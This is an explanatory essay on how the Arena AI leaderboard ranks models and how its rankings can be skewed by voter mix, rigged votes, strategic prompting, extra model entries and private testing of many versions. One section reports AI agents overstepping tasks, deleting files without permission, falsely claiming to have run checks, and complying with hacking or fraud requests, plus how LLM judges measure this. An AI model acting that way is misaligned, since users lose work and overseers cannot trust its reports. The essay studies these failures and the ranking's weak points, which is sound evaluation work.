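Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factual accuracy scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal." Anthropic's models were generally more popular, and OpenAI's newest models were more accurate. When Arena gave factual accuracy more weight in the ranking, most of the top models lost points, and Meta's and Baidu's models fell sharply.

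The fall of the top models is less damning than it sounds, because models picked for being the best on one measure will tend to look worse on another that is only loosely related to it, just as the tallest people in a room are unlikely to also be the heaviest. The weak correlation is more important, because it means that a reader can infer little from a model's popularity about how often it is wrong.

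Accuracy alone would be a poor replacement for votes. Under Arena's rules, a model that makes no checkable claims can't lose a battle on facts. If its opponent's claims are mostly true, the result is a tie, and if they are mostly false, the opponent loses. A model could therefore do well by saying nothing useful, so Arena combines accuracy with votes, giving accuracy a default weight of 25 percent. The fact check also misses omissions. An answer about a medicine can be entirely true and still leave out a crucial warning. The fact-checker is itself a set of AI systems. Arena calibrated it against verified examples, but the announcement doesn't give its error rate.

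Arena's "expert" category compares models on expert prompts, but anyone can vote, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison with specialists. People who ask advanced legal questions probably know more law than the average visitor, but some will be asking because they don't know the answer.

### Who votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, but its voters are not a random sample of any population. Chiang and colleagues expected most early users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoyed trying new models. The audience must have widened since then, because Sacra counted more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries by 2025, up from 800,000 a year earlier. But the voters are still people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models and then chose to vote.

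If a crowd's mix of voters differs from the population's, collecting more votes from the same mix doesn't correct the result. Suppose that people under 40 prefer model A to model B by 55 to 45, and older people prefer B by 60 to 40. If four fifths of the voters are under 40, A wins with 52 percent of the vote. In a population split evenly between the two age groups, B would win with 52.5 percent.

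Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, built an alternative called HUMAINE. Prolific's *Leaderboards* describes it as a ranking of 27 models by more than 20,000 participants, whom the company recruited to fill demographic quotas. Readers can compare results across 22 demographic groups. The ranking method is close to Arena's, with an extra allowance for ties, so differences in results would come mostly from who judged and what Prolific asked them to do.

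The HUMAINE paper, which drew on participants in the United States and Britain, found that preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic trait. A model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. The top place was more stable. With the results weighted to match census figures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a 95.6 percent probability of being the best overall. The make-up of the crowd therefore seems to matter less for a clear leader than for the closely ranked models below it. Prolific sells access to balanced panels, so it benefits if people believe that balance matters. Its participants also volunteered for online work, and none of the quotas selects for expertise in medicine or law.

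People's tasks can differ as much as their ages. In 2025 Willison was suspicious of Arena's ranking because it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, in 20th place. His example shows why a reader with particular needs may find an average over everybody's prompts unhelpful, however representative the voters are, though one programmer's favourite can't show that the ranking is wrong. Separate rankings for separate kinds of work help such readers more than a balanced panel of voters would.

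### What a voter can and can't judge

For some claims, the voter is the final authority. If most people find one model's tone warmer, it is warmer in the only sense that most of them care about. The same is largely true of whether a joke is funny or a summary is easy to read. To describe the gap that Arena fills, The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) cites questions such as which model "actually feels better to use." Voting is about the most direct way to answer that.

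The next question in that article is which answers a human would trust. Votes can mislead here because people can trust a wrong answer. A patient comparing two explanations of a blood test can say which was clearer, but usually not which was medically sound. Someone who asks for a login page can see that it works, but a flaw that lets strangers read the password database stays hidden until somebody exploits it. Voters can judge usefulness only in part. They can tell at once whether a recipe looks appealing, but they have to cook it to find out whether it works.

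HUMAINE suggests that people notice this limit. When Prolific asked participants to choose an overall winner, 10 percent of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 65 percent on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, but it seems at least as likely that an ordinary conversation gives people very little evidence about safety.

Votes are least informative when a model hides what it did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites) clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception, and five involved deception that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Because the catalogue includes only cases that somebody discovered, it can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour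 is, and it will contain few of the most successful deceptions.

### Judging what an agent did

Arena has faced this problem since June 2026, when it introduced Agent Mode, in which visitors give models longer tasks. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 of these tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5 percent, followed by research at 10.8 percent and planning at 10.6 percent. A task can involve dozens of commands, and few people will read them all before giving an opinion.

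For the main agent rankings, users supply the tasks and their reactions. Arena records clicks on approve and disapprove buttons and looks for praise and complaints in what people write to the agent. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines praise and complaints with task completion, how well users can steer the agent, and how reliably it uses the command line. The choice of signals affects the ranking. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but on task completion alone it came second, just behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5.

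None of these signals would reliably catch an agent that deletes a file and doesn't mention it. Arena therefore launched its Alignment Index in October 2026, covering 27 models and about 90,000 real sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorised actions (doing something the user didn't ask for), false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished work that the agent hasn't done). Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading ones still deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

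The order of the models differed from the coding ranking. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's models taking several of the top places. Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, though it was second in the November coding ranking. People may well be happiest with an agent that is not the most careful.

The index appears on a site famous for voting, but users supply its tasks, files and permissions rather than its scores. Deciding whether an agent exceeded those permissions, or told the truth about its work, requires comparing its messages with the record of what it did. With 90,000 sessions to label, an LLM judge almost certainly does this. The crowd makes the test realistic, which should reduce the problem of models recognising a staged scenario, but the quality of the result depends on the judge.

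An LLM judge's errors can matter a great deal when misconduct is rare. Suppose agents misbehave in 2 percent of 90,000 sessions, and a judge catches 90 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 3 percent of the good ones. It will correctly flag 1,620 sessions and wrongly flag 2,646, so most of its flags will be wrong. If it misjudges one company's models more often than another's, the ranking will change too.

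*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how an evaluator can guard against this. It used an LLM judge that followed a written decision procedure for each kind of misbehaviour to review about 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. For every transcript, the judge recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether that was a "tough call," and whether the behaviour was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, contained evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as hard-to-reverse destruction. The researchers then refined the procedures, taking particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

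The "tough call" label is especially useful for unauthorised actions. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes three old drafts, reasonable people will disagree about whether it had permission. Reporting the number of tough calls shows readers how much of a model's score depends on such disagreements.

The judge can be checked against people, but a good overall result can hide a bad one. Prolific's own test, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), covers 37 kinds of behaviour in staged conversations that put a model under pressure over several turns. To check the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, Prolific had 50 people rate a sample of the responses. Their ratings had a high correlation with the judge's, at 0.84. But on the criteria for outright failure, which is what an index of misconduct has to count, the judge's F1 score was only 0.33. F1 combines the share of failures the judge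 marks that are real with the share of real failures it finds. If people and the judge each marked 30 failures but only 10 were the same, F1 would be 0.33.

The choice of judge could also matter. Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do, while Prolific measured a bias towards related models of 0.01 points on a five-point scale. These results may be compatible, since choosing the better of two answers leaves more room for taste than scoring a response against a description of bad behaviour. That is a reason to prefer narrow questions, such as whether the agent ran the test it claims to have run.

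Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty about the order of the models. Ninety thousand sessions divided among 27 models is about 3,300 each. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its sessions, we would expect about 33 cases, but chance could easily produce anything from 22 to 44. Models ranked next to each other may therefore be impossible to tell apart. Opportunities to misbehave also vary between sessions. An agent needs a tool to delete a file, for example, and Arena found that about a quarter of sessions in a week of Agent Mode data used no tools.

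In December 2026 Arena used its crowd in another way, to rank agents by how often they carry out dangerous requests. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), the company picked 735 requests involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each of them five times on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in an environment cut off from the internet. Other models graded the results. The public unknowingly wrote the requests, and Arena did the rest, much as a central evaluator would.

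On average the agents complied in about 15 percent of runs, ranging from 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each request was run five times, and the models complied at least once with 28.8 percent of requests on average, and the MiniMax model with 68.3 percent. The runs were separate and nobody pressed the agents, although 凤凰网 presents this result as agents giving way when someone keeps asking. If the MiniMax model had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have complied at least once with about 95 percent of them. The actual figure is lower because the model reliably refused some requests and often carried out others.

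The ranking also shows that a final answer can reveal little about what an agent did. In 29.5 percent of cases, an agent used a tool on the task before refusing it. That first action may often have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but a voter who saw only the refusal could not tell.

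## How votes become a ranking, and how the ranking can be steered

An Arena vote compares only two models, but in November 2026 the site's text leaderboard ranked 421 of them. That makes 88,410 possible pairs, far too many for voters to compare each one thoroughly. Arena fills the gaps with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the strengths of the two models, *a* and *b*:

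P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Arena reports strengths on a scale that comes from chess ratings, where a lead of *d* points means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against the lower-rated model, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. Leads at the top of the table are much smaller. In November Arena had the second model at 1522 points and the third at 1511, and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6 percent of votes. Even the leader, at 1526, should beat the model in 20th place only about 56 percent of the time.

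Arena's software, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made public, finds the set of strengths that would make the recorded votes most probable. With these strengths, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each model as that model actually had. This lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats C 64 percent of the time and C beats B 64 percent of the time, A is 200 points above B, and the formula predicts that A would beat B in 76 percent of votes. A model's score can therefore also change because of votes between other models.

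Arena can account for biases it knows about by adding terms to its formula, as it does for style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias before counting these votes.

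### How certain the order is

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. The leader scored 1526, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes. The second model had almost five times as many votes and an interval of plus or minus 5. Precision grows with the square root of the number of votes, so halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. The interval doesn't account for biased or dishonest voters.

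Since November 2025 Arena has shown two kinds of rank. The raw rank puts the scores in order, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above its lower limit. In November the leader's spread was 1 to 3, the third model's was 1 to 8, and the model in 50th place could have been anywhere from 29th to 61st. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. By that rule the leader was tied with the fourth model, because both could have been third, even though their score intervals didn't overlap.

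Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. To correct for this, in July 2025 it started to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. This widened the intervals, because the scores now depend more on small numbers of votes. Arena's claim that this reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs is slightly overstated. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, uneven pairing would make some scores less precise but wouldn't bias them. Reweighting helps because the formula is only approximate. A model may do unusually well against certain opponents, and without the weights its score would depend on how often Arena paired it with them.

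Scores in the middle of the table are so close that a small change can move a model many places. Five more points would have moved the model in 50th place to around 35th, even though a model with a five-point lead over another wins only 50.7 percent of the votes between them.

First place can depend on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest change that would put a different model on top. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes or deleting five was enough. Some other rankings were more stable. In a set of 29,849 votes on models that can read images, changing the leader took 25 reversals. The problem also occurs outside AI, since reversing 15 of 109,892 results changed the top of a basketball ranking.

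These are worst cases, because the researchers knew the whole record and picked the most influential votes, and an ordinary attacker can't reverse votes that other people have cast. When the researchers made 30 random changes, the overall order barely moved. Three votes out of 57,000 were enough to change the leader mostly because the top two models were nearly tied and the ranking had to put one of them first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the overtaking model's whole interval had to end up above the other's. That took 13 times as many changes on average, though in several rankings changing less than 5 percent of the votes was still enough. Looking at the intervals instead of the rank therefore makes a reader much harder to fool.

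### How a third model can reverse two others

More votes would settle a near-tie, but they wouldn't fix a weakness that Arena's method shares with the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Arena's voters don't rank all 421 models, but the best-fitting strengths must predict each model's actual number of wins. So if every pair meets equally often, Arena's method ranks models by their total wins over all rivals, as the Borda count does. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 proof of this connection by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. Arena's reweighting evens out the pairs, which probably brings its ranking closer to a Borda count.

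Suppose 45 voters prefer A to B and 55 prefer B to A. With only two candidates, B wins by 55 votes to 45. Then C enters, and the 45 rank the three A, C, B, while the 55 rank them B, A, C. A first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place nothing. A gets 90 points from its own supporters and 55 from the others, for a total of 145. B gets 110, all from its own supporters. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

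The same thing happens on Arena's scale. If we turn these preferences into 100 votes on each pair and fit the Bradley-Terry model, A scores about 92 points above B. The formula predicts that A will beat B in 63 percent of votes, but A actually wins 45 percent.

This isn't obviously a mistake. The 45 voters who put C above B gave real information about B, and a leaderboard meant to show how models do against each other has to depend on which models are included. The problem is that the competitors choose which models to include, as if candidates for mayor could add names to the ballot.

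The effect appears on a modest scale in real data. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, from a public set of Arena votes, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. For 38 percent of models, including or excluding one other model made a bigger difference than removing the same number of random votes could. These shifts happen even when everyone uses the leaderboard honestly.

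### Rigged votes

A dishonest voter first needs to know which models wrote the two answers. Arena hides the names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports identifying the model that wrote an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. Hiding the names therefore prevents casual favouritism but probably doesn't stop a determined attacker.

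The simplest attack is to vote for one model whenever it appears. In an offline copy of Chatbot Arena without bot protection or other defences, Huang and colleagues could change the ranking with roughly a thousand such votes. That figure leaves out the battles in which the favoured model doesn't appear, which the attacker also has to sit through. With more than 190 models on the site at the time, each took part in about 1 percent of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, count those battles too, and estimate that gaining a single place takes more than 10,000 battles for a low-ranked model and 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

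Min and colleagues then showed how an attacker could use the other 99 percent of battles. Since every score depends on all the votes, a vote against the model just above the favoured one can help, whichever model it is up against. They tested this on a copy of the site with about 1.7 million old votes on 129 models. Twenty thousand rigged votes raised the favoured models by about ten places, compared with an average of four when the attacker rigged only the votes in battles that included the favoured model. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but the ten-place gains took 20,000. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place. It fell further, to between four and six places, when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles.

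Fleisig and colleagues tested strategic voting on a smaller set of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models. They let the attacker cast up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total, and assumed that it knew which models it was judging. In one version, the attacker calculated before every vote which choice would help the favoured model most. This raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could gain more than ten. In another version, the attacker voted for the favoured model if it was present and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. The largest gain fell to 15 places, but this simpler rule could lift 15 different models into the top five, compared with eight for the first method. Gains of two or three places required less than 2 percent of all votes.

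Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to double the original, and found that the number of rigged votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. Arena's live text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a gain that took 2,000 rigged votes in their data would take about 100,000 there. The code and search leaderboards have only around 100,000 votes each, so the original figures apply more directly to them.

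I would treat 100,000 as a rough guide only.

Fleisig and colleagues made their larger datasets by reusing the same votes. The attack by Min and colleagues gained ten places with little more than 1 percent of the votes in its dataset. The table's size and how crowded it is both matter. The best predictor of how far rigged votes could move a model was the number of rivals within 50 points above it.

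### Stopping dishonest voters

The most direct defence is to make rigging the vote expensive. When Huang and colleagues began their work, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a way of detecting malicious users. They then worked with the site's developers to add logins and more tests to keep out bots. They found that the defences make an attack substantially more expensive. Hypothetically, if each verified account could cast 50 votes a day, 20,000 votes would take 40 accounts ten days. That would deter most hobbyists, but perhaps not a company with a product launch at stake.

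Arena can also look for suspicious behaviour. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice 100 times in a row. The rule removed 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who abstains whenever the favoured model is absent. An attacker who votes at random in those battles escapes the rule, so the researchers also tried a statistical test that compares each person's votes with the normal pattern. The test caught random voters and one version of the researchers' own attack. But when that attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, detection fell to 20 percent and it lost less than 15 percent of its gain.

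Another option is to filter votes regardless of who cast them. Min and colleagues discarded votes for a model that past results gave less than a 30 percent chance of winning. This reduced the gains from manipulation from nine or ten places to six or seven. But the filter also discards legitimate wins by weaker models. If a model really wins 25 percent of its battles against a stronger one, the filter throws away all those wins, and the gap between the two looks much larger than it is.

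Arena uses several filters of its own. In July 2025 it reported that limiting the most repeated prompts removed about 10 percent of votes, and that under 4 percent of votes came from conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity. In September it began to remove votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous. These figures measure how many votes Arena discards, but not how much manipulation it prevents.

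Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether someone's votes always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it. They also want to stop people from viewing many battles without voting. Neither measure would reliably catch a group that divides the cheating among its members, or a person who cheats only some of the time.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

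Voters can steer the ranking without voting dishonestly, through what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting. Most models are better at some things than others, so someone who wants to help a model that is good at Hungarian can write prompts in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. The favoured model will win more often than usual, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model wrote which answer.

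In their data it raised models by up to 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. A sudden increase in Croatian prompts would be easy to notice, so they repeated the experiment with less conspicuous categories, such as whether a prompt called for creativity or mathematics, and still found gains of up to 14 places.

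The gains reported for languages are probably too high. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues picked the language in which it ranked best, including languages with as few as 20 battles, and then added copies of those battles. If a model had been lucky in 20 Scots conversations, those lucky results were counted thousands of times. A real attack would use new prompts, and some of that luck would disappear in the new results. The researchers also found that gains tended to be larger when the best language had fewer battles, which is consistent with this explanation.

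A natural defence is to sort prompts into groups and fix how much each group counts. Fleisig and colleagues propose this, along with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar prompt counts for less, but they didn't measure how well either works. Giving every language equal weight would be risky, because a few hundred votes in Scots could outweigh a great many in English. Weighting each language by how many people use it would avoid that, but someone would have to decide on the weights.

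Even without an attacker, Arena's own decisions change the mix of prompts. The battles it created from one-model chats have longer and harder prompts, and more coding, than its ordinary battles. Adding them changed some scores slightly, but there is no neutral mix it could have used instead.

### Extra models

People who enter models can exploit the Borda problem. To lift A over B, they can enter more models like C, which lose to A but usually beat B. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. For each of their 55 models, the researchers found the existing model whose copies would raise its rank most, and added up to ten copies. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven.

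They then combined nomination with strategic prompting, which produced rises of up to 45 places. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places this way, fewer than did so with rigged votes alone. The calculation assumes that each copy would get the same results as the original.

Working out which model to copy, or which language to use, took less than five minutes on one processor for all 55 models. Getting the copies onto the leaderboard would be harder. Arena lists only publicly available models, and each needs at least 1,000 votes first. Ten near-identical entries would surely attract attention, although a company could enter several similar versions of a model for ordinary commercial reasons.

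A company can also gain by entering copies of its own model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to a lottery ticket. Two identical models will get slightly different scores because different people vote on them, and the company can advertise the better one. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 percent.

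A few extra points from luck can move a model up many places. If a model's true score is 1474 and its interval is plus or minus 10, the better score from two copies will be about 3 points too high on average. In Arena's November table, 3 points would have moved a model from 43rd place to about 33rd.

Hays and colleagues ran a fuller simulation, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven places or more with just one extra copy. Gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so these gains came entirely from chance. They would disappear with unlimited votes, but C would still reverse the order of A and B.

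### Rules that resist extra models

Arena could limit how many similar models a company may enter, but it can't easily tell which models are similar. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that works without this information. Each company ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies of a model and the one it ranked first gets 1470 points while the other gets 1480, both end up with 1470. The company has to rank the copies before it knows which will score higher by luck, so it gains nothing by entering the second one.

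They prove that under this rule a company can gain very little by entering copies, and that the possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate. Their simulation results are consistent with this. If companies rank their models correctly, the rule also can't increase the largest error in the scores.

Companies may not rank their own models correctly, though. They may not know which ones people will prefer, and a wrong guess lowers a good model's position however many votes it gets. They may also have a reason to lie. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model could lead its category. If the company ranked them honestly, unlucky votes for the closed model could also lower the open-weight one, so the company would do better to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring a company's ranking once the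 votes clearly separate two models, or applying it separately within each category.

Fleisig and colleagues instead change how much each win counts. Their method borrows from the harmonic Borda count, in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, A would then get 72.5 points and B 70. C's entry still reverses the result, but by only 2.5 points. There is also some evidence from real elections. Researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

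For a leaderboard, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by win rate, then give more weight to wins by models near the top. They tested several blends of this harmonic weighting with the ordinary one. A blend that was three quarters harmonic cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the method prevented the most extreme jumps without making the typical model harder to promote. Even without an attack, it reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models.

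They considered that blend the best compromise. An even blend is also a good option, since it cut the largest gain to 10 places, lowered the average to 2.63 and reversed only about half as many pairs. Full harmonic weighting did poorly, with an average gain of 4.39 places. All these results come from one dataset and one kind of attack, and Fleisig and colleagues say the effect on other kinds of manipulation still needs testing.

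### Has anyone done it?

These studies all used copies of old votes or simulated new ones, and Fleisig and colleagues chose not to try to move the live rankings, for ethical reasons. The results show that the method can be manipulated and roughly how much effort that would take, but they are not evidence that anyone has rigged Arena or that any model owes its place to manipulation.

When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed only minimally, so the votes that the filters can recognise had probably had little effect on the order. Filtered votes aren't necessarily fraudulent, either. Arena says its test for anomalous voters removes people who vote arbitrarily, and many of them may have been bored. But experiments by Min and colleagues show that a careful attacker could get past such filters, and outsiders can't look for such an attacker because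 Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes.

A company may also have little need to buy accounts and fake votes, which could cause a scandal if anyone found out. Arena's rules already allow developers to test several unreleased versions of a model and choose which one to release.

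## Selective disclosure: testing many versions and showing one

A developer can mislead readers by testing ten versions of a model and announcing only the best score. The votes may be honest and the calculation correct, but readers will assume the score came from a single attempt.

Selective disclosure means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. An auditor can check published results for signs of contamination, where a model has already seen the questions, or vote fraud, where some of the votes are false. Selective disclosure is harder to find this way because the evidence is in the unpublished results.

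Developers can use private testing on Arena to try many versions of a model and show only one. A developer enters unreleased versions under code names, the public votes on them, and Arena gives the results only to the developer.

### Luck and taste

Every score contains some luck, and the standard error is the typical size of that luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues that made private testing controversial, gives a standard error of about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, for a model facing equally strong opponents. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

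Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions. Each is as likely to score above its true level as below it, so the chance that all ten score below is 1 in 1,024. On average, the best of the ten will score 1.54 standard errors above its true level, or about 10 points. Each further version adds less, and the best of 50 would average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Fresh votes remove this advantage, because the winning version's luck in its first 3,000 votes doesn't make it more likely to be lucky in the next 3,000.

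In practice the versions differ, because developers vary the training data and methods. Say the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an illustration by Singh and colleagues. Luck raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, so the best of ten will score about 1.54 × 21 = 32 points above the average version. Luck accounts for 6.3²/21², or 9 percent, of that lead, which is 3 points. The other 29 points are a real difference that will remain when new votes are collected.

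They are real only in the sense that Arena's voters prefer that version. Whatever the voters' reasons, the developer has used their votes to find the version they rate highest, and a competitor that entered only one version hasn't had the same chance.

### The 27 versions from Meta

Singh and colleagues used about 2 million battles and records of 243 models from 42 developers. These didn't cover private testing, because Arena removes private battles from the data it releases. So from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that visited the site, asked the models to identify themselves and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the 5,864 battles they collected shouldn't have affected the rankings.

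The answers suggested that 27 private versions came from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller sample from the leaderboard for models that read images added 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about who made it. Seven of Meta's 27 models, code-named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", were identified from between one and four answers each. But Arena did not dispute the count in its point-by-point reply. Private testing was clearly common, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

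### How much choosing helps

The first version of the paper included a simulation in which private testing raised a company's best score by about 100 points. Arena objected strongly, pointing out in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so the width determined the size of the gain. Arena ran its own simulation, based on real votes and using identical versions of a model, and got a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

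Arena was right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues replaced it with one that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model, and the gain fell to about 50 points for 20 versions. (A summary in the revised paper still gives the old figure of 100 points, now for only ten versions.) They also added a separate calculation for identical versions, which gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 versions. That is a little high, since the exact average is the 14 points given above, but the two sides now roughly agree on how much luck can add to a score.

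They disagree about the rest of the gain, which depends on how much the versions truly differ. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this part isn't a bias, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That argument holds for a reader who only wants to know which model voters like. But the gain is a problem for anyone who treats the ranking as a measure of general quality, because a company can raise its place by testing more versions.

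Even an 11-point difference can matter for a while, since that was the gap between second and third place on the text leaderboard in November 2026. A lucky score also has its effect early, because a company announces it at launch and few people check again after a few thousand more votes.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing, using models from Cohere, where several of them worked. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and complained that the researchers had left them out. The revised paper includes them, and they support Arena's reading. With intervals of about plus or minus 21, two identical models should differ by around 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.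 But the criticism doesn't depend on an unusual gap, because a company that has both scores can publish only the 1069 and gain four places without having a better model.

The second experiment used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. These intervals overlap slightly too, but chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points only about 3 percent of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a true spread of 20 points between versions is plausible.

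### Who was allowed to do it

Singh and colleagues described private testing of multiple versions as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

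The Cohere figure is a fair answer to the charge that Arena favoured big companies in general, though some of those nine were the researchers' own experiments. It doesn't explain Meta's 27. Arena's claim that nothing was unstated is also hard to reconcile with its promise, in the same reply, that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple versions, which would be unnecessary if the old rules had made this clear. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes a passage of the paper saying that Cohere's staff learned that this was allowed only after they had asked Arena why their own model appeared so rarely.

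Arena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which is meant to stop companies from reporting the highest score they got in testing. Willison found this disappointing, because a company can simply release the version with the highest score. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release, so readers could judge for themselves. If all 21 versions scored highly, the company has probably built a good family of models, but if one scored highly and the other 20 were mediocre, the high score looks more like luck or a close fit to the voters' taste.

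### Votes as training data

Private testing also gives companies data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt people send to it, and a developer that tests more versions receives more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent.

Arena did not deny that the shares were unequal. It said this was because it shows the best models more often, and the biggest laboratories often have several of them. But it objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models on the leaderboard, because this left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the share at 40.9 percent with those models included. The revised paper treats open-weight and open-source models as separate categories.

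One of the paper's most striking comparisons is weaker than it looks because it uses each company's highest daily rate. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for the small company Reka. The daily samples contained 100 to 200 battles, and a company with more models in the sample had more chances to produce a high rate, so the paper in effect reported the best of many results. A real difference surely remains, since luck alone can't explain a gap this large.

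To measure the value of Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in their training mix, which contained 0, 30 or 70 percent Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the one with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent, and the one with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. The paper's best-known number, 112 percent, is the relative increase in win rate from the first copy to the third.

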